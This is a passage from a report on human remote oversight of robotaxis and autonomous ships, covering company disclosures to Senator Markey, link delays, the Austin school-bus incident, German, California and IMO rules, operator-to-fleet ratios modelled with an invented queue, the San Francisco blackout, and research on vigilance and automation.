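| Remote monitoring | The vehicle, while a person watches its data or cameras | The vehicle, unless the person intervenes | The vehicle |
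| Remote assistance | The vehicle, with a person interpreting what it cannot | The person advises, and the vehicle accepts or rejects the advice | The vehicle |
| Remote driving | The person, mainly through cameras | The person | The person |

One control room may do more than one of these jobs. For example, staff at the robotaxi company Zoox monitor the whole fleet but advise a car only after it sends a request.

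The most detailed public account of this work in the United States comes from seven companies' replies to letters Senator Edward Markey sent in February 2026. All seven replies are in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from a developer of driverless trucks. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, presents the senator's findings. The replies mostly describe how the companies intend their systems to work. Only Waymo mentions an outside audit of its remote assistance, which the certification company TÜV SÜD carried out in 2025. The audit compared Waymo's practices with an industry consortium's guidelines, so it shows little about how often agents make mistakes.

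### From request to resumed motion

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a pick-up area where stationary traffic blocks its lane. The letters from Motional and Waymo describe much the same process:

1. The car recognises that it needs help, stops safely and sends a request. At Motional, the request includes information about the scene and a plan for getting past it.
2. Software assigns the request to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must have passed a test for that type of request.
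3. The agent examines the scene. Motional's agents receive data only from the sensors and cameras that face outwards. Zoox's can see and hear what the car's system does, and can also see what it intends to do next.
4. The agent approves the car's plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to pass the blockage.
5. The car checks the suggestion against its latest sensor data. If an object is in the way, it stays where it is.
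6. The car moves off, and the agent becomes available for the next request.

If this fails, the car stays in its safe state and Motional may send someone to it. Waymo gives an example of the check in step 5. One of its cars waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

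Many requests never reach step 4. Waymo states that its cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent answers. A request also does not always mean that the car is stuck. Waymo says its cars send some requests even when they could confidently proceed, and other requests have nothing to do with driving, such as those to check whether a car is clean.

### What seven companies allow

None of the seven companies lets remote staff drive its vehicles in normal service, and Aurora and May Mobility give their staff no means of doing so. Interiano argues that the lack of remote driving controls improves security, because an attacker who broke in could not steer or brake a truck. An attacker might still send a false suggestion, but the truck would have to check that it was safe before acting on it.

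Tesla allows the most direct control. Its staff can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed, unlock its doors, restart its systems or change its destination. If everything else fails, they can drive it remotely. They can take over only when the car is stopped or moving at up to 2 mph, and the car limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this so that a car in a bad position doesn't have to wait for a first responder or an employee to move it.

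Waymo states that nobody can start driving its cars remotely, but it has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in the outside lane of a fast road, next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with its wheels at a fixed angle until it has left the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way link delay | Typical shift | If help does not arrive or the link fails |
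|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not disclosed | 12 hours | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | 8¼ hours, including breaks | Not described |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not disclosed | The car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops. |
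| Nuro | United States, cities not named | 200 ms | Not disclosed | The car enters a safe state. |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | 7½ hours of active work, plus breaks | Not described |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | 9 hours | The car keeps driving until it finds a place to pull over. |
| Zoox | Several US centres, cities not named | 333 ms at worst | Not disclosed | The car can pull over by itself. |

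Several of the delay figures come from later correspondence with Senator Markey's office. They are not strictly comparable, since Waymo gives medians while others give ranges or worst cases. Motional's cars also typically have a supervisor on board, so its remote staff work under easier conditions than Waymo's.

The senator criticised Waymo most strongly for its Philippine centres. About half of Waymo's agents work there and hold Philippine driving licences, so they may never have taken a US driving test. Waymo replies that it trains them in US road rules and that a senior team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police. But ordinary requests can also affect how a car drives, so knowledge of local traffic law matters for those too.

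### The missing figures on how often vehicles need help

Senator Markey asked how many requests the vehicles send per mile or per trip, and what share of them lead a person to change the vehicle's plan. No company answered either question.

Waymo says the raw number of requests is irrelevant to judging its system because the cars resolve so many themselves. It also considers the figures a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility argues that comparisons could mislead because its rate changes constantly and companies count requests differently. Nuro cites security, privacy and commercial secrecy. Aurora offered a private briefing. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Without the total number of interactions, these shares do not show whether its cars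 need help less often.

Senator Markey's office responds that the companies are hiding how autonomous their vehicles are. It especially criticizes Tesla, whose staff can drive the cars and whose "Full Self-Driving" product still needs constant human supervision.

A bare count of requests would be hard to interpret, as May Mobility says, because a cautious car may send more requests than a reckless one. A common definition would solve much of this problem. The most useful figure would be the share of requests in which a person's answer changed what the vehicle did, because it would separate real dependence from routine checks. Regulators can also obtain such data whatever the companies prefer. California's counts of remote assistance stops, which Hubbard reported, cover part of what Waymo declined to tell the senator.

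### How far a car travels during a delay

A remote link delays both the images sent to the operator and the reply sent back to the vehicle. Waymo's link to the Philippines has a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, so a round trip takes about 500 milliseconds. The operator also needs time to understand the scene and decide.

A car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres a second, so it travels about 6.7 metres during a 500-millisecond network round trip and about 67 metres while a remote operator takes five seconds to decide.

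| Speed | Distance during a 0.5-second round trip | Distance during a 5-second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2 mph | 0.4 m | 4.5 m |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 22 m |
| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 67 m |
| 65 mph | 14.5 m | 145 m |

In remote driving, the driver sees the road after a delay, and the car carries out each command after a further delay. If the car drifts to the left, the driver corrects it late and may overcorrect, because the effect of the first correction has not yet appeared on the screen. If a remote driver takes one second to react to a hazard, a car at 30 mph travels 13 metres in that time, and the round-trip delay increases this to 20 metres before the brakes start to work. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car would travel less than 7 metres in the same total time, which is a good reason for keeping the limit low. Senator Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier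 and colleagues for the estimate that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

Remote assistance can cope with much longer delays because the car is usually standing still or moving very slowly, so it covers little or no distance while the agent thinks. The car also checks the advice against new sensor data before acting, so it should not hit something that has moved into its path since the agent looked. The main effect of a late answer is that the car waits longer, which can still matter if it is blocking an ambulance or standing in a fast lane.

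The senator's office points out that Waymo's link to its overseas staff is two-thirds slower than its link to its US staff. The difference is 200 milliseconds per round trip, which would lengthen a five-second decision by 4%. Distance is therefore a weak objection to overseas assistance, though it would be a serious problem for driving the cars remotely from overseas. The office says no research or federal standard has established how much delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

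The office also argues that vehicles that pull over when they lose the link must depend on it in dangerous situations. But a car that can stop safely by itself needs the link to continue its trip, not to avoid a crash. The argument is stronger when stopping is dangerous or the car needs advice to reach a safe place.

Seconds also matter after a collision. Waymo designs its alerts to reach an operator about 100 milliseconds after impact, and designs the car to pull over whether or not the operator confirms the collision. No person can assess a scene that quickly. Waymo does not explain in its letter whether its cars would stay still if someone might be trapped underneath, as someone was in the Cruise collision.

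### The Austin school bus, 12 January 2026

All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would not follow unsafe advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, three weeks before the senator's letters shows a weakness in that assurance. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus in this state to stop, including those coming the other way. The incident then developed as follows:

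1. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, travelling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same.

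Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and five of them had human drivers.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". Possible causes include a poor camera view, a hurried glance or a misunderstanding of the prompt. Link delay is an unlikely cause, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car moved off. The agent was in the United States, so requiring every agent to work there would not have prevented the error.

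The check on advice did not help in Austin because the agent supplied a fact about the scene, not a path that the car could check for objects. The car had requested that fact because its software could not determine it reliably. The route past the bus may have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. Zoox promises that its cars will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", but a car can detect such a conflict only if its own software interprets the relevant part of the scene correctly.

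The companies' claim is therefore credible for obstacles, where the sensors provide independent evidence, but much weaker for questions of interpretation, such as what a signal or a police officer's gesture requires the vehicle to do. Vehicles are also most likely to need a person for these questions. Outsiders cannot estimate from one incident how often agents get them wrong, and the companies withheld the figures needed to do so.

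One partial remedy is to require stronger evidence for a "No" than for a "Yes", because a wrong "No" may lead the car to drive past children who are crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait a little longer than necessary. After a "No", the car could stay put until a second agent agreed or its own cameras no longer showed a stop arm. This would cause some needless waiting, but only near school buses.

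The NTSB published these findings as preliminary on 3 March 2026 and does not appear to have announced a probable cause since. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November federal regulators began examining whether Waymo's earlier software recall had fixed its cars' behaviour near school buses.

### Legal duties on the road

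The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, so companies largely set their own rules except where a state intervenes. Germany and California have both passed laws on it, but the laws assign duties differently.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the automated driving and authorise manoeuvres. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal. The supervisor may authorise the manoeuvre only if it does not endanger traffic. The supervisor must also switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that it is necessary, respond to reports about the condition of the vehicle's equipment, and contact the passengers at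 once when the vehicle enters a safe state.

These duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal, so the supervisor does not have to watch it all the time. The act also requires the vehicle to check the supervisor's advice. It must reject any manoeuvre that would endanger people and enter a safe state instead. As in Austin, though, it can do this only if it detects the danger.

California places most duties on the company. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how the rules developed. Since 2018, companies testing driverless cars have had to maintain a link that shows a remote operator where the car is and what condition it is in, and lets the operator talk with passengers. A 2024 law, AB 1777, added several requirements for emergencies:

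- a telephone line reserved for emergency services
- a way for a remote operator to immobilise the vehicle
- a way for emergency officials to move it or have it moved
- a two-way voice link for first responders in certain vehicles.

Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message to keep its vehicles out of an area. Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that vehicles already inside must leave immediately or the company may lose its permit.

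The new regulations, which took effect in April 2026, require a company to file a report whenever one of its vehicles stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives it away, on the spot or remotely. The company must state how long the vehicle stood there, what staff tried before someone drove it, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at the same time. The last item should help regulators find common-cause failures like the one suspected in Wuhan. The reports leave out stops that a remote agent resolves with advice alone, so they measure failures of remote assistance but not how often vehicles need it.

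The regulations also let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) impose milder penalties than suspending a permit. For example, it can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or area of operation, or require a person in the car. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent, but nobody has to identify the agent whose advice the car followed.

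Germany's approach makes it clear who must authorise a risky manoeuvre, but the supervisor depends on the data the vehicle sends and may be blamed for a poor camera view or a badly worded prompt. California's approach puts the pressure on the company that designs the screens, prompts and training. That seems better after an incident like the one in Austin, because the company can change all three.

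### Oversight duties at sea

The IMO's safety code for autonomous ships gives remote staff much broader duties than robotaxi companies do. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, and nearly all its provisions state what "should" happen. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). National authorities decide when to apply it. After governments have gained experience with the current code, a mandatory version is due for adoption in 2030 and would come into force in 2032.

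Under the code, remote operators should be able to understand what the ship's systems report, check the systems' decisions and override them if necessary. Operators responsible for the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" from automated functions, with ample time and enough information to do so. Waymo's agents only answer requests and have no duty to be ready to take over.

Speed partly justifies this difference. A cargo ship in open water may have many minutes before a collision, while a car may have only seconds. But near the coast, even trained people on board may not have enough time, as the *Dali*'s crew found. Designers therefore cannot count on a remote takeover everywhere a ship sails, and they still need the fallback states that the code requires.

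The code sets out several conditions for remote control:

- Override controls should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the systems they override.
- Only one place should be able to control the ship at any moment, and displays on board and ashore should show which one it is.
- Remote operators should have qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers doing the same work, plus training in remote operation.
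- The radio link should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the ship should enter a fallback state if necessary when the link gets worse.

An override used from shore can never be fully independent, because it also needs the communications link. If the link fails, only the ship's own systems or someone on board can act. National standards for remote operators are unfinished. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency was still developing its own when it issued *MGN 703*, its guidance on remote operators of small uncrewed vessels.

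### Whether a ship's master can work ashore

The master, or captain, is legally responsible for a ship. Under the code, every ship has one human master at any time, whatever its level of automation. The master may work in a remote operations centre, and several masters may take turns during a voyage. Before each handover, the new master should have enough time to learn the ship's situation. If anyone is on board, however, the master should be too.

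Nautilus Federation's *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee* reports that the seafarers' union Nautilus argued strongly for the last rule. The rule is understandable, since people on board may need someone with authority beside them in a fire or an evacuation. Under it, the Norwegian ships controlled from Horten would need to keep their captains for as long as they carry any crew.

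The rule could be awkward in practice, because if an engineer boarded a crewless ship at sea to repair a pump, the master would have to go as well. Read literally, it would even require a master on board when the ship rescued people from the water. But the code's chapter on rescue calls for a way for them to communicate with the remote operations centre, which suggests that its drafters imagined them on board without a master.

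Critics doubt that a master ashore can keep a ship as safe as a master on board can. *MASS*, an article in the mariners' magazine Seaways, argues that crewless ships are not yet as safe as conventional ones, largely because their communication links are unreliable and expensive. The code requires them to be as safe as conventional ships, so if the article is right, national authorities should not yet approve them for routes with poor coverage. Approval would be easier to justify for a short coastal route with two separate links.

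The legal scholar da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, describes a "capability gap" when a company makes someone responsible for a ship without giving that person the information, time or controls needed to command it. The international law of the sea requires each country to exercise effective control over ships under its flag and to make their masters help people in danger. A master ashore can order a ship towards someone in the water, but cannot rescue them unless the ship has equipment that works without a crew.

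Da Luz proposes that governments use the trial period to test difficult situations, including handovers between centres, weak communication links and attempts to override a system under time pressure. They would learn more from failed interventions than from a count of uneventful voyages. The code calls for ships to store at least 30 days of data, detailed enough to reconstruct human and automated decisions, so investigators could check whether a master had a chance to act. It does not settle who would be liable if the master had no such chance.

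Putting one master in charge of several ships would widen the capability gap, because two ships may need attention at once. IMO's members postponed the question of whether to allow this until after the trial period. For now, each ship operated from a remote centre should have its own document setting out its minimum staffing, and the centre needs an approved plan for how its staff divide their watches between ships.

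## How many operators a fleet needs

The number of vehicles one person can look after depends mainly on how often each vehicle needs help and how long the help takes. Researchers who study human control of robots call this number the fan-out. Their formula for it works reasonably well when requests are spread out, but badly when many vehicles need help at once.

### The fan-out formula

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the formula in this form:

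vehicles per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore that level. Suppose a vehicle runs for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. While it runs, the operator can help 10 others for a minute each, so one person can handle 11 vehicles. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so by the same calculation, one driver can handle only one car.

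The formula assumes that the vehicles are alike and independent, that each needs help just as the operator finishes with another, and that interaction time is fixed. Olsen and Wood, who tested an early version in *Fan-out* (2004), argue that interaction time should grow with the number of robots, because the operator has to choose which one to help next and recall what it was doing. They also found that their first measurements of neglect time were too high, because people often redirected a robot early when they saw trouble ahead or did not trust it. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person.

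Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones wait for an operator's attention, which the formula leaves out. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. The drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue while the operator dealt with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. Adding these waits to the interaction time reduced the predicted capacity in the busier session by between 36% and 67%. In the example above, an average wait of 1 minute would cut the fan-out from 11 vehicles to 6.

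One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. People who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention. Only three people used each version, and because everyone had four drones, the experiment does not show how performance changes as the number of vehicles rises. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

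*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) compared one person guiding a single robot at a time with one person guiding four at once, across 20 cluttered scenes. Each scene had a five-minute limit, so guiding four robots at once reduced the maximum operator time from 100 minutes to 25. However, the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded slightly less often.

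If a robotaxi's software recognises a problem and calls for help, the car avoids most of the delay caused by problems going unnoticed, but it can still face a long queue for an operator.

### A queue with invented numbers

Suppose a company has 800 vehicles on the road and 70 operators, who take 30 seconds to answer a request. These numbers and the request rates below are invented.

On a normal day, each of the fleet's 800 vehicles sends one request per hour, which comes to about 13 requests a minute. Each request occupies an operator for half a minute, so about 7 operators are busy at any moment. The other 63 are free, and almost no vehicle has to wait.

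Then a problem affects the whole city, and each vehicle needs help after every two minutes of driving:

1. If all 800 vehicles kept driving, they would send 400 requests a minute.
2. Each operator can answer 2 requests a minute, so 70 operators can answer 140. A queue begins to form.
3. A vehicle in the queue stands still and sends no new requests. As the queue grows, fewer vehicles are driving and the rate of new requests falls.
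4. The queue stops growing when new requests have also fallen to 140 a minute. At one request per two minutes of driving, this happens when 280 vehicles are driving.
5. The operators are answering another 70 vehicles, which leaves 800 − 280 − 70 = 450 waiting.
6. Since 140 vehicles leave the queue each minute, each one waits about 450 / 140 = 3.2 minutes.

The fan-out formula gives the same limit. With a neglect time of 2 minutes and an interaction time of half a minute, each operator can handle 5 vehicles, or 350 in all. The remaining 450 vehicles wait in the queue. On the normal day, the same staff could handle 121 vehicles per operator, or 8,470 in all, about ten times the fleet.

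Stopped vehicles make no new requests, which limits the queue but also makes the overload harder to recognise. A supervisor who watched only incoming requests would see 140 a minute, exactly what the staff can answer, while more than half the fleet stood still. The number of waiting vehicles is a better warning, but it leaves little time to act because the queue reaches about 95% of its final length within six minutes of a sudden change.

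The example probably underestimates how long answers take, since questions are also harder in an emergency. If each answer took 60 seconds, 590 vehicles would be waiting, each for more than 8 minutes.

### The San Francisco blackout, 20 December 2025

A real overload of this kind began with a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E. It cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but some first asked a remote assistance agent to confirm that they could go. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives these approximate times:

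| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cope without notable problems for several hours. |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power. |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual number. Answers slow down, and some cars wait at intersections. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park cars or recall them. |
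| Next day | The service resumes, except in areas still without power. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, about two per car. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

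A minority of the stops hindered emergency services. According to SFCTA, at least three cars were involved, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The telephone line for first responders was also overloaded. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold.

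Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and released it three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, the company declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the queue without knowing how many requests there were and how many agents were on duty that evening.

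Koopman, the robotaxi safety researcher who analysed the Cruise collision, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and apparently no software failure in the cars. Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and Koopman thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would have. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith also argues that a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane while waiting for advice might belong at Level 3, not Level 4.

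Waymo replies that it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that it is now adapting them to the fleet's current size. In its filing, the company denies that the blackout raised safety or reliability issues that require new rules from the regulator. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told the hearing that the company forecasts demand and can increase the supply of remote assistance to match.

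The critics' reading fits the evidence better. Waymo itself says it kept a procedure that no longer suited the size of its fleet, which is a management problem. The cars coped for five hours, so suspending the service at the first dark signal would have been premature, but almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes the mayor, Daniel Lurie, as saying that Waymo responded well after the city told it about the problems, but needed to be more proactive.

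### Ratios on roads, at sea and in the air

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 300 people working 40 hours a week, though some news reports treat 70 as the total remote staff. The fleet had grown to 4,000 vehicles by October, according to DiMauro, and Waymo does not appear to have published a newer number of agents. If it still had 70 on duty, each would serve 57 vehicles. Keeping the February ratio for the planned 20,000 vehicles would require about 470 agents on duty.

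| System | What the person does | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | Answers requests | 43 |
| Massterly's ships in Norway | Monitors and can take over | 2, with 3 in a trial |
| Simulated drones | Plans missions and intervenes | 1 to 12 |
| Simulated remote-driven trucks | Drives | 2 |

The drone range comes from earlier experiments cited by Cummings and Mitchell, so it is a poor guide to what a delivery company could safely manage. The truck figure comes from *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), which simulated 125 remote drivers replacing 250 drivers in cabs. A remote driver can handle only one truck at a time, so the saving comes from switching trucks between trips.

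Each operator oversees far fewer ships than robotaxis because ship operators have broader duties. British MCA guidance for small uncrewed vessels tells owners to consider how many operators they need in all conditions, including emergencies. If a vessel temporarily has too few operators, it should enter a safe state until enough are available. Robotaxi companies could adopt the same principle while still assigning more vehicles to each operator.

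Estimates for roads depend heavily on how often vehicles are assumed to request help. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a calculation by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The calculation assumes one five-minute request per 397 hours of driving, based on how often Waymo's test cars disengaged their automated driving in 2018. California's 2026 figure of one remote assistance stop per 206 miles works out at one every 14 hours if the cars average 15 mph, which is almost 30 times as often.

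Goodall's calculation also does not cover a citywide surge. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models driverless taxis that request help in groups. Even with the study's largest batch size, 500, a fleet of 1,000 would need at most one operator per vehicle. But a ratio near that would remove most of the savings from automation, so companies have good reason to look for other ways to handle surges.

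### Preparing for a surge

The table applies several remedies to the invented fleet during its citywide problem.

| Change | Vehicles driving | Vehicles waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 450 | 3.2 minutes |
| Vehicles need help half as often | 560 | 170 | 1.2 minutes |
| Answers take 15 seconds | 560 | 170 | 36 seconds |
| 70 more operators | 560 | 100 | 21 seconds |
| The company parks 450 vehicles | 280 | 0 | None, if requests are evenly spaced |

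Waymo has concentrated on reducing its cars' requests for help. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more information about the dark signals there. Jain said the company can send instructions to the fleet so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

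Such an instruction is a group command, since one message replaces many separate answers. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a study of military robot swarms, points out that sharing one command among many robots greatly reduces the interaction time per robot. However, a wrong group command could send hundreds of cars at once through intersections where they should have waited, whereas a wrong answer to one car affects only one intersection. Each car therefore still needs to check for crossing traffic, and the command should expire or cover only a limited area.

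A priority queue helps the most urgent vehicles without reducing the total delay. If one request in ten went to the front of the hypothetical queue, those vehicles would wait less than a second, because an operator becomes free about every 0.4 seconds. The average wait for the others would rise from 3.2 to about 3.6 minutes, which is acceptable if the urgent car is blocking an ambulance.

Waymo told the city that it has created a system for prioritising problems. But a car may not recognise that it is blocking an ambulance, so the company also has to answer calls from first responders quickly. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, from July 2026, a state law requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

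Early suspension can keep stopped vehicles out of traffic without reducing the number driving. In the example, 280 vehicles are driving either way, and the 450 that are parked would otherwise be standing in traffic. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let it act sooner. Suspension still hurts passengers, since San Francisco's BART trains and Muni light rail also cut their service during the blackout. It also works only if the cars can find somewhere to park without help.

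Reserve staff can help with any kind of surge, but they must be trained and available within minutes. Agents who normally serve other cities could help, though customers there might wait longer. Cummings, who led the drone experiment and later advised the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Cummings and Koopman favour extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many staff it had added.

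Some surges would overwhelm a fleet even with plenty of agents. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Waymo blamed severe congestion, crowds and unplanned road closures, and that some cars ran out of charge while idling. An agent cannot advise a car to move when it has nowhere to go, so keeping most of the cars away from the event would probably have helped more than extra staff.

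## Why people miss failures after long periods of watching

Control room staff have too little to do on most shifts, though a surge of requests can overwhelm them. A metro controller may watch trains run normally for months and then have only seconds to recognise a failure. People are bad at this. The best-known explanation is in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

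### The tasks nobody could automate

Designers often automate a job because they consider the operator slow and unreliable. They give the computer every task they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, mostly watching the computer and taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argues that taking over is harder than the old job. It requires manual skill, an understanding of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. Operators gain all three by running the process, which the computer now does. Because they usually take over in abnormal conditions, they need more skill than an ordinary operator.

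Watching an automated system is also harder than it looks. A company installs a computer because the computer makes decisions faster or better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions. The person cannot follow them in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would never learn how. The most successful systems rarely need a person to step in, so they may require the most spending on training.

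The argument applies most directly to people who watch, such as metro controllers and the staff at Horten. Waymo's agents answer requests throughout their shifts, so they get plenty of practice handling blocked lanes, but probably much less handling collisions and citywide failures.

### Four effects and the experiments behind them

Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare signals, falls with time. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's experiments for the claim that it is "impossible" to watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's participants spent two hours watching a pointer that jumped forward once a second. They had to respond when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about one in six of these double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. The decline was large, but they still caught over 70%,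 so "impossible" is too strong.

Remote operators can face longer and quieter shifts. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated uncrewed vehicles for four hours, with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for almost a third of the session but did well by looking back at the screen often enough. Distraction is therefore less dangerous when work arrives slowly and fairly regularly than when a failure needs a response within seconds.

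Over-trust can affect someone who is alert and busy. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Participants caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all of the missed faults, so over-trust seems to be partly a way of saving effort for other work.

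Someone who notices a problem still has to rebuild situational awareness, an understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Understanding a road scene takes less time. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated traffic clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then placed the cars on a plan. Their placements improved as the clips lengthened to between 7 and 12 seconds, while their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels 94 metres in 7 seconds and 161 metres in 12.

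Skill loss is less uniform than Bainbridge expected. She described how experienced plant operators move a process smoothly to a new setting while beginners overshoot, and predicted that experts who only watch would become like beginners. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The experiment did not follow the pilots over time, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. The results are still worrying for remote operations centres, where operators spend most of their time diagnosing problems and making decisions.

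### Whether more automation makes failures worse

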